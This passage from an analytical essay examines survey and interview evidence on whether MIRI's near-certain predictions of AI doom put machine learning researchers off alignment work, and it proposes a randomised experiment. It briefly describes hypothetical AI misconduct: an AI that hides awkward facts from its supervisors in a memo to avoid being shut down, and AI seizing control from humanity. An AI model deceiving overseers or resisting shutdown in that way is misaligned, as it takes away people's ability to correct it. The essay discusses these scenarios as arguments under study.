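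Coherent extrapolated volition is the term most closely tied to Yudkowsky, and 8 percent knew it at least fairly well. That figure is at best a rough guide to his readership, because someone who knew his work only from the TIME article would have had no reason to learn the term.

Most machine learning researchers can't have been following the debate closely enough to know what the post was about, which is evidence against the claim that it turned the field against alignment. But alignment never needed to recruit most researchers, and the people it might have recruited weren't typical of the profession. Suppose that 50 researchers out of 1,000 would have moved into alignment if nothing had put them off, that 100 of the 1,000 read the post, and that it discourages one in five of the potential recruits who read it. If potential recruits read it no more often than their colleagues, five of them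 see it and alignment loses one person, or 2 percent of its intake. If all 50 read it, alignment loses ten people, or 20 percent. It's unlikely that every potential recruit saw the post, but people who are curious about alignment are surely more likely than others to read a forum that discusses it.

A reputation can also reach many more people than a text. For example, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's article about a large survey of AI researchers by University College London (UCL), opens with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and with a nickname, the "guru of the AI apocalypse". It names neither man and gives none of their reasons. Someone who had met MIRI's views only in this form would know that a guru expects everyone to die, but not that he had told people to keep working or that his estimate depended on how people build AI. They might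 find this version more off-putting than the original, and they would still tell Field that they had never heard of instrumental convergence.

Some of Field's respondents had clearly heard the conclusion that AI will destroy humanity. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one wrote that people "think AI will eventually behave in a way that will destroy humans". Another complained that people expect AI to become conscious and try to eliminate humanity, as in the films. It is unclear from these answers whether the respondents were thinking of Yudkowsky, another researcher or Hollywood.

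### Were the best-informed researchers more worried?

Field found that experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Both results are the opposite of what one might expect if contact with the alignment literature repelled people. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

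The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate the risks is −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The group that knew scalable oversight contained perhaps 20 to 25 people, so the 15 percent who agreed were three or four people. The comparison is also harder to interpret because this group may have included the seven safety researchers, whose average answer to the question about turning AIs off was so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven were in the group, a little over 20 percent of its other members agreed, and the gap with everyone else shrinks by about a quarter.

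Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. Field's pattern would also appear if the literature repelled people early. A researcher who looks at one post, decides that the author is a crank and stops reading never learns the vocabulary. In the survey, that researcher counts as unfamiliar and unconcerned, as does a colleague who has never come across the subject. To tell the two apart, a study would have to ask people why they stopped reading or follow them from their first contact.

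Most researchers in Field's sample did not dismiss the danger altogether. Some 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Because 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 percent of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that people generally overstate them. These experts would be natural recruits for alignment, but a near-certain estimate might annoy them.

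The three professions disagreed more about whether people overstate the risks than about whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement that people overstate the risks averaged 3.57 in industry and 3.27 among academics, but 1.57 among safety researchers. The averages were much closer on whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and even industry averaged 3.71. All of these figures probably overstate sympathy for alignment somewhat, because nine in ten of the people Field wrote to didn't answer, and researchers who were tired of hearing about doom would have been among the least likely to respond.

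### Five percent before and after

The best-known figures on what machine learning researchers believe come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median respondent answered 5 percent. The mean was about 16 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. Even if everyone else answered zero, that mean allows at most about 18 percent of respondents to have answered above 90 percent. Near-certain doom was therefore a minority opinion among published researchers a year and a half after Yudkowsky's post.

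In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction, and the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked the same question in the summer of 2022, a few months after "Death with Dignity" was published, the median was 5 percent again. MIRI grew more pessimistic over those six years, but the typical researcher evidently neither moved towards its position nor came to dismiss the danger as imaginary.

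These researchers did change their minds about other things. AI Impacts reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which used mostly identical questions fourteen months apart, the expected time until AI matches human performance fell by one to five decades, depending on how the question defined the milestone. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment stayed at 5 percent. Pessimists may find this exasperating, since less time to solve alignment ought to mean more danger. One possible explanation is that researchers had watched systems improve but had seen no evidence about whether advanced AI would be hostile. Another is that people write 5 percent when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

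The survey itself offers some support for the second explanation. Grace's team asked a different group of respondents a narrower version of the question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans being unable to control future AI systems. The median answer was 10 percent. A catastrophe with one cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so at least some respondents were reacting to the wording rather than reporting a settled estimate.

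People still quote the figure as if it were a measurement. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Half the respondents gave 5 percent or less, and the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts' *FAQ* tries to correct misunderstandings of the method and mentions another survey in 2024, whose results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

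### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticised these surveys and ran a larger one of their own. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking for the probability of extinction treats respondents as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about harm. They wrote to almost 100,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. More than three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a probability.

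Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4 percent (about 126) named existential risk. It ranked sixteenth among their worries, behind hype and well behind malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and job loss (7.1 percent).

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 percent figure a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. They counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0 percent, and Karanam, who coded most of the answers, acknowledges that the 3 percent figure is therefore incomplete. Three further categories could also include people with concerns like MIRI's: "advanced AI" (2.0 percent), unspecified "safety" (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). One answer could fall into as many as three categories, so all five together cover at most their sum, 12 percent. Between 4 and 12 percent of researchers therefore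 named alignment or something close to it as their greatest worry.

That is consistent with a median p(doom) of 5 percent. Many researchers who thought AI had a one in twenty chance of ending human civilisation, but were certain it would fill next year's election with fake videos, would name the videos as their main worry. The UCL question shows what is foremost in researchers' minds, which may be a better guide to their choice of work than a probability they made up for a questionnaire. It shows very little about how many of them think extinction is possible, because a worry that came second for everybody would score zero.

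The answers contain hints of irritation. One respondent, whose main worry was malicious use, made a point of saying they were "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI". Another complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". The UCL team filed the second answer under hype, with complaints about exaggerated commercial promises, so the totals don't show how many researchers were irritated by predictions of doom and how many by commercial promises. None of them can have been reacting to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which appeared more than a year later.

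The UCL respondents' main worries varied a lot with their beliefs about AGI. About half (51 percent) agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 percent about hype. Among the rest, 1 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10 percent about hype. A researcher who doubts that AGI will ever exist has no reason to consider how likely it is to kill everyone, and will probably hear a p(doom) of 99 percent as more of the hype they already dislike. They would have to accept several earlier claims, starting with the claim that AGI will exist, before Yudkowsky's post could persuade them.

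About 87 percent of researchers in the UCL sample thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9 percent thought that the risks are greater. But researchers who are optimistic about AI overall often have serious concerns too. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group of AI scientists, 41 percent of 2,352, saw both high risks and high benefits.

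### Opinion about speed

By November 2026 researchers seemed much more alarmed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. In the UCL survey of 2024, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). Opposing the fastest possible development is different from favouring a slowdown or a halt, so the two results may not show a rise from 40 percent to over 50 in two years.

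The comparison doesn't work, because the two surveys asked about different things. A researcher who is content with the present pace would oppose both going as fast as possible and slowing down. Opposing maximum speed is the weaker position, so opinion may have moved further than those figures suggest. Or the 2026 survey may have reached people who were more worried to begin with. A change in who answers can easily move a percentage by ten points.

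Neither result measures p(doom) either. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well want companies to slow down, because 5 percent is an enormous risk by the standards of any other industry. They may also want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections. The 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for the means to control the pace of automated AI development, but their statement gave no probability of disaster. Support for MIRI's preferred policy can therefore grow without anyone adopting its p(doom) estimate.

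### Did alignment work grow after 2022?

Alignment work grew after the estimate of near-certain doom became famous, which suggests that the estimate did not have a strong and general tendency to drive researchers away. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, although it disbanded the team less than a year later. In November 2023 the British government founded an institute to test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

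Prominent researchers also became more willing to talk about extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023, called for the world to treat the danger as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, both signed it. The Center explains in its introduction that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept the statement short to make this easier. Because the statement gave no probability, people who put the risk at 5 percent and people who put it at 99 percent could both agree with it.

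None of this shows that MIRI's pessimism helped, or even that it did no harm, because any of several other changes could have brought people into alignment research. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, eight months after "Death with Dignity", and GPT-4 followed in March 2023, the same month as Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Researchers who had thought human-level AI was generations away could now use a system that held conversations and wrote code. Companies had much more money and a commercial reason to make their products behave as intended.

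Because so many causes acted together, a count of researchers is not enough to tell even whether the doom message had a positive or a negative effect. Suppose that 400 more people worked on alignment at the end of 2023 than at the start of 2022. ChatGPT might have attracted 500 people while talk of dying put off 100, or it might have attracted 350 while Yudkowsky's warnings inspired another 50. Anyone deciding how to speak about the risk would draw opposite lessons from these two cases.

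Researchers answered the 2022 AI Impacts survey after "Death with Dignity" was posted and before ChatGPT was released. In it, 69 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it then had, up from 49 percent in 2016, so support for this research had grown considerably before ChatGPT. The surveys can't show what effect the post had, because only the last few months of the six years between them came after it. At most, they show that MIRI's reputation, which had been gloomy for years, had not made safety research broadly unpopular among people who publish at the main conferences. Respondents who wanted more safety research were also not necessarily doing any themselves.

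### Public replies to MIRI's certainty

Surveys included no questions that named MIRI, but a few established figures commented on it publicly. They were roughly divided between those who rejected the danger itself and those who worked on alignment but disagreed that doom was nearly certain.

Yann LeCun is the best-known example of outright rejection. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put p(doom) below 1 percent. He had made up his mind long before "Death with Dignity", so it did not drive him away. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that the desire to dominate is a product of human evolution, not of intelligence, and that people are wrong to imagine intelligent machines will have it. He disputes a premise of the argument for doom, and presumably would have done so just as firmly if Yudkowsky had said 20 percent.

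Paul Christiano published a detailed reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, two weeks after it appeared. He began by listing substantial points of agreement. He thought there was a good chance that powerful AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity, and he didn't think the world was on course to prevent it. But he thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations and then asserted conclusions much stronger than the arguments could support.

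One of Christiano's examples concerns the claim that humanity has only one chance to align a dangerous AI. He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but argued that this doesn't mean they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He thought Yudkowsky wrongly inferred the second claim from the first. He also expected AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they became capable of taking over. Christiano's points give machine learning researchers something to investigate.

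Christiano had been working on alignment for years, so his reply can't show how the message affected newcomers. His disagreement was also never reassurance. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, took up alignment in the months when MIRI was most pessimistic. In June 2022 he took leave to spend a year on AI safety at OpenAI. He had known Yudkowsky's arguments for many years. By his own account, he had held back mostly because he couldn't see a problem on which he could make progress, with either a mathematical theory or experiments to show him when he was wrong.

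That November Aaronson divided people who worry about AI into two denominations, Orthodox and Reform, borrowing the names from Judaism. The Orthodox, whose leading figure is Yudkowsky, expect a sudden and probably fatal leap to superintelligence. Aaronson counted himself among the Reform, who expect a less abrupt future in which people misuse AI as well as lose control of it. They think that work on existing systems can teach us something about later ones. At OpenAI he worked on hiding a statistical signal in a chatbot's text so that others could tell that a machine had written it. Yudkowsky would not have expected such work to save anyone. But the problem was well defined and its answer could be checked, which was enough to bring Aaronson in after years of warnings had failed to.

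Like Christiano and Aaronson, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejected near-certainty of doom. So did many of the safety researchers in Bensinger's 2021 survey, who were mostly far less pessimistic than MIRI's staff. Researchers have never had to be nearly certain of doom to work in the field, and these people engaged with MIRI in detail without sharing that view.

Researchers who might have joined them but lost interest because of MIRI's certainty are much harder to identify. The alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered told Ladish so, but Ladish didn't report that this person stopped working. The commenter's brother who thought Yudkowsky cultish did refuse to engage, but mostly because of much older episodes. Neither is a documented case of a machine learning researcher who was considering alignment and gave up the idea because of the near-certain estimate. The lack of a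 documented case isn't strong evidence that there were no such people. Christiano and Aaronson wrote long public replies because they cared about the subject, but a graduate student who read the post and chose to work on computer vision instead would have had no reason to announce it.

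## What happens when researchers meet the arguments

Graduate students who quietly lose interest in alignment leave no record, but researchers can be shown the arguments and asked what they think. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, did this in video calls with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) records a call with a machine learning researcher on 2 February, and *Interview with cvgig* (2022) records one with an anonymous computational neuroscientist on 24 March. Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" on 1 April, so none of the researchers could have been reacting to it.

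Four later projects also recorded how researchers or audiences responded to arguments about AI risk. Including the earlier project, only one of the five used a speaker from MIRI, and none compared responses to a near-certain estimate with responses to a lower one.

### Objections to the argument itself

Gates picked 92 of the interviewees from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and added five on recommendation. About two thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. The invitations offered payment and didn't mention AI safety, so they probably attracted few people who wanted to defend or attack it. Gates recalled that fewer than one in 20 people replied, and suspected that those who did were unusually sociable.

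In each call, Gates described an AI that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to turn such wishes into something a machine can reliably optimise. The AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it sends its supervisors a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward facts. Gates asked whether two arguments were valid: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Both arguments ended with "and this is dangerous", but neither included a probability, so the interviews tested the reasoning behind MIRI's position and not its near-certainty.

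Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Of the 91 who responded to the second argument, 55 called it valid and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 did both. Only 41 percent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and many were working out their opinion as they talked. The counts are rough because one person did most of the coding and nobody checked it systematically.

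Interviewees who rejected the first argument often expected developers to solve such problems as part of their ordinary work, or to catch them in testing before release. Some pointed out that people are imperfectly aligned with one another too. The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would give a system an objective with such side effects, or that humans and other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen interviewees said they were more worried about misuse.

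Most of these objections are about engineering. A researcher who expects testing to catch the problem wants to know why it wouldn't, and MIRI's answer is that a capable system would have reason to wait until testing is over. Hearing that doom is 99 percent likely tells the researcher how confident the speaker is, but not why testing would fail.

### Texts that researchers liked

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, ran a pilot study of introductory material. They asked roughly 28 authors, chosen at random from three machine learning conferences, to read or watch eight pieces and rate each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows the pieces' approximate ranks, with a range of ranks where Gates and Burns treated several as tied.

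| Author of the piece | Liked | Agreed with | Found informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano | 6–7 | not placed | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

No piece came from MIRI. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell are all established AI researchers. Gates and Burns concluded that the readers preferred technical writing by people from their own field. They most often complained that the pieces were too philosophical, too speculative or too focused on existential risk and fear. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from AI researchers.

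Carlsmith's last place complicates the view that MIRI's numbers are to blame. In the 2021 report behind the talk, Carlsmith, a philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent by 2070, close to what the typical machine learning researcher says in surveys. His readers can't have disliked the talk for predicting near-certain doom. They may have disliked its abstract style or its subject, but the study can't separate these because Carlsmith and Cotra were also the most direct about existential risk.

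Researchers made similar complaints in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Asked what was most implausible or problematic, one participant answered that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that the writer had extrapolated naively from a graph. Russell's excerpt was the best received of the four. An essay by Russell with nearly the same title ranked only in the middle in Gates and Burns's study, but the other readings there included pieces by Steinhardt and Bowman.

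Several people who discussed the pilot online thought it measured the wrong thing. Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and never claims that AI might end humanity, so it contains less to dislike. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read it and continue their career as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field. Gates and Burns hadn't asked how much each piece changed anyone's mind.

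Another commenter suspected that the readers were responding to the authors' reputations, and suggested swapping the names. Gates agreed that reputation probably mattered a lot, although Gates isn't an AI researcher and Gates's own talk came second. But the talk reported on interviews with researchers much like the viewers and addressed their objections. The viewers also knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet.

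### Leading with extinction

Marius Hobbhahn gives the most explicit advice against alarmism in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). He was a doctoral student at the time and counted 100 to 200 conversations, including brief chats, talks and poster sessions, mostly with other doctoral students in Europe. He found them more open than he had expected, but most "really dislike alarmist attitudes", and they took him less seriously when he introduced the problem as a risk of extinction. He recommended starting with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to control a system or understand what happens inside it.

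Hobbhahn explained the reaction by comparing it with his own when somebody tells him that fertiliser or nuclear power plants will end civilisation. He is sceptical, mainly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism. Academics who have never heard how AI might cause extinction are in the same position, and conclude that the speaker wants attention or doesn't do serious research.

A reader asked whether Hobbhahn's own poster was alarmist too, since it mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did get to the topic of extinction, but usually after other things, and that the wording made a big difference. He thought it was clearly more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments for extinction but that even experts are highly uncertain than to say "We're all gonna die". This is the closest any of the five projects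 comes to comparing near-certain doom with a lower estimate, and it is only one man's impression.

The impression deserves some weight because Hobbhahn wanted these people to take AI risk seriously and had years of practice at persuading them. But he didn't choose at random who heard which version, and he kept no count of the results. He also shifted over the years from trying to convince people to explaining why some researchers are worried. Meanwhile, AI systems improved and he became more senior. He acknowledged that his conversations might have become easier because his pitch was better, people trusted a doctoral student more, or he had lowered his standards.

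A speaker's manner could produce the same pattern. Gates, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), compares interviewing to therapy and suspects that the relationship between two people affects how open they are, apart from the strength of the arguments. Gates came across as friendly and had a post at Stanford. Researchers might be more receptive to a friendly colleague who thinks doom is 99 percent likely than to a contemptuous one who thinks it is 10 percent likely. Hobbhahn's experience can't rule this out.

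The framing of a survey put off at least one prominent researcher. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Taking part required him only to give a probability, not to believe in near-certain doom.

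Members of the public also seem to prefer other subjects to existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Because the test compared topics, it can't show whether a warning about extinction works better when the stated probability is 20 percent than when it is 99 percent.

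Leaving extinction out also has a drawback. One of Hobbhahn's readers pointed out that academics already confuse AI safety with fairness or self-driving cars, and will keep doing so if nobody tells them what the worry is. Hobbhahn agreed that the subject should come up, but thought it could wait half an hour. A speaker with a p(doom) of 99 percent could follow this advice without lying about that estimate. The title "Death with Dignity" instead put the conclusion before any of the arguments.

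### How far opinions moved

Gates's interviews are best known for the finding that 51 percent of researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. On 29 July 2022, four to six months after the calls, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask whether the interview had had such an effect, yes or no. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said yes. The email also asked interviewees for permission to share their transcripts, and Gates did not send it to the other 11 because they had already given permission.

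The interviewees weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the rest. The sceptics may have come to accept the argument, or they may have thought about it properly for the first time and found better reasons to reject it. There was also no comparison group. By July the interviewees had seen several months of rapid progress in AI, and some may have read "Death with Dignity" in the meantime.

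Of the five, only Field assigned material at random. The readings were Russell's excerpt; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning mainly about other technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a WIRED article on preventing the malicious use of AI. The WIRED article, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, served as the baseline. None of the readings came from MIRI.

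Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Afterwards they agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article produced similar responses. Field suggests that experts have stable worldviews that are hard to shift with a short text.

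The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small and answers that varied, a simple comparison would usually detect a difference between two texts only if their readers ended up about one point apart on the five-point scale. One point is half the gap between industry researchers and safety researchers on whether people overstate the risks. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading makes the test more sensitive, but it would still miss a modest effect. The final figures also leave out any researcher who found the reading irritating enough to quit.

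The larger shifts in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* were among a live audience. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

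| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had known nothing about the subject. Overall, 29 people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer twice. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median's jump from 50 to 70 percent looks larger because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median had to be one of those midpoints.

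Of the five projects, this one comes closest to a test of MIRI's message, since MIRI's president delivered it and the book's title implies that almost no one would survive. None of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimate of the risk, which is evidence against the idea that a blunt warning generally repels newcomers. But they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they already put the risk far higher than AI researchers do. Most of them also remained well short of near-certainty, which the survey listed as a separate answer, "Above 95%".

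Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't say how many people would have changed their answers after a different talk, or after an hour without any discussion of AI. The audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they would include anyone who left because the talk annoyed them. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the study.

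Their likelihood ratios also overstate the evidence. For the people with a little familiarity, they report that the data are 512 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as under chance. Nine people in that group changed their answers, all upwards. If up and down were equally likely, this would happen once in 2⁹ = 512 times. It is certain under the hypothesis that everyone who moves will move up, but they chose that hypothesis because it fitted the results. The hypothesis also doesn't distinguish between people whom the arguments persuaded and people who wanted to be polite.

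The ten self-described experts are too few to show that MIRI's message fails with specialists, but their responses matter most here because they look like evidence that it does. None of the ten raised their estimates, yet the true share of such experts who would do so could still be as high as 26 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound), because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. That range includes the 22 percent who raised theirs in the group just below them. The two decreases among the experts could easily be due to chance, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

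The "experts" were people who said, after the event, that they had already heard or read about the arguments for existential risk at an expert level. This group could include an activist or a philosopher and leave out a specialist in computer vision. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject, and nobody asked how many worked on machine learning.

Even if the experts' estimates really fell, the cause may have been a good argument for optimism rather than Soares's certainty. Kestin had asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and may therefore understand human goals. He and Soares suggest that this point could have appealed most to people who knew the subject well.

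### From agreement to work

People can accept an argument without wanting to work on the problem. Gates asked interviewees whether they would do alignment research, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. Among those who had also judged the alignment argument, about a third were interested or already doing such work, whether or not they called the argument valid. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed firmly unconvinced, so the sceptics who were asked may have been unusually open to alignment research.

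Interest was also a poor guide to action. In the July follow-up, 12 of the 82 respondents (15 percent) said the interview had led them to do something new in their work. None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the call, which Gates (2022) notes with some surprise in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 replied to the email, and none of them reported a new action. This may be a coincidence, since it would happen about one time in six even if they were as likely to act as everyone else. It is still a reason not to treat "I might be interested" as a forecast of what someone will do.

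Gates found that the interviewees wanted to know which alignment problems were close to their skills and research. Hobbhahn had learned the same thing, and would suggest reward design to reinforcement learning researchers and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to people who trained neural networks. Some academics preferred to describe their existing work as safety research without changing it, as he admitted he had once done.

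Career incentives were another obstacle. Doctoral students need publications to get their next job, and Hobbhahn says they knew that other academics might not take alignment seriously. Even people who agreed that the problem was very large and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did. In a later review of the post, he wrote that the lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society he had since spoken to were more receptive, but that probably fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed their actions.

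A researcher who can't publish on alignment has the same problem whether they hear a p(doom) of 10 percent or 99 percent. The number might make them more or less willing to take a career risk, but having a suitable project and a supervisor who approves of it may matter more. If so, MIRI's message could change researchers' beliefs a lot and still have little effect on how many of them work on alignment.

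### The missing experiment

To find out whether near-certain doom puts researchers off, somebody would have to vary the number while keeping everything else the same. A good experiment would also vary the talk of dying and the speaker, each independently of the number:

- The text gives the chance of catastrophe as either 10 percent or 99 percent, with the same time limit and the same assumption about how people build AI.
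- It urges readers either to die with dignity or to look for ways to win.
- It comes either from Yudkowsky or from a researcher whom the participants know from conferences.

This makes eight versions, and each participant would read one, chosen at random. Every version should contain the same arguments and the same list of things a machine learning researcher could do. Otherwise the hopeful version might do better because it offers a remedy rather than because of its tone. Fear-appeal research suggests that offering a remedy could matter.

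The speaker is the hardest part to vary without deceiving participants. Yudkowsky would presumably not sign a text that puts the chance of doom at 10 percent, and few conference speakers would sign one that puts it at 99. The experimenters could invent two authors with different careers and tell participants the truth afterwards, but this would test the effect of a type of speaker, not of Yudkowsky himself. They should also ask beforehand what participants know about him, since those who recognise his arguments may attribute them to him even if his name is missing.

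The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people.

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Interest of 30% or 40% | 350 |
| Interest of 30% or 35% | 1,370 |
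| New action at work by 10% or 15% | 680 |
| A move into alignment by 1% or 2% | 2,310 |

Detecting a ten-point difference in interest therefore takes about 700 people in total. The same 700 are enough to test all three questions, because half of them read the higher number, half read about dying and half read Yudkowsky's name. Testing whether the higher number reduces interest more when it comes from Yudkowsky takes about four times as many people, or 2,800, if that difference is also ten points.

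These numbers are large but realistic. At Field's response rate of about 10 percent, 700 participants would require 7,000 invitations and 2,800 would require 28,000, far fewer than the University College London team sent out. The invitation should follow Gates's example and not mention AI risk, so that people like Dietterich don't decline before reading anything.

The analysis also has to include everyone who received a text, even those who stopped reading. Suppose 100 people get the 99 percent version, 40 of them give up in disgust, and 24 of the remaining 60 become interested. Another 100 get the 10 percent version, 10 give up, and 30 of the remaining 90 become interested. The 99 percent version interests a larger share of those who finished reading (40 percent against 33) but a smaller share of everyone who received it (24 percent against 30).

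Interest is the easiest outcome to measure, but Gates's follow-up shows why measuring it isn't enough. The experimenters could offer a link to an introductory course and record who enrols, then check a year later who has published on alignment or changed jobs. Researchers probably move into alignment so rarely that only an experiment with thousands of participants could detect a difference.

Another group could read only two newspaper-style sentences saying that a well-known AI pessimist expects everyone to die, which would test the effect of Yudkowsky's reputation without his arguments. If interest fell in that group but not among the people who read his arguments, the main problem would be his reputation.

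## Whether the number or the speaker matters: the warnings of 2026

Nobody has run that experiment, but the autumn of 2026 offered a rough comparison. Researchers from the leading AI companies began warning the public about extinction, and most of them gave it a lower probability than Yudkowsky does. They also had a credential he lacks, which was experience at the companies that build the models. If everyone had welcomed their warnings, it would be hard to tell whether the lower number or the speaker was the reason. But many people rejected the warnings, and the reasons they gave help show which objections to MIRI are really objections to near-certainty.

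### Ten weeks of warnings

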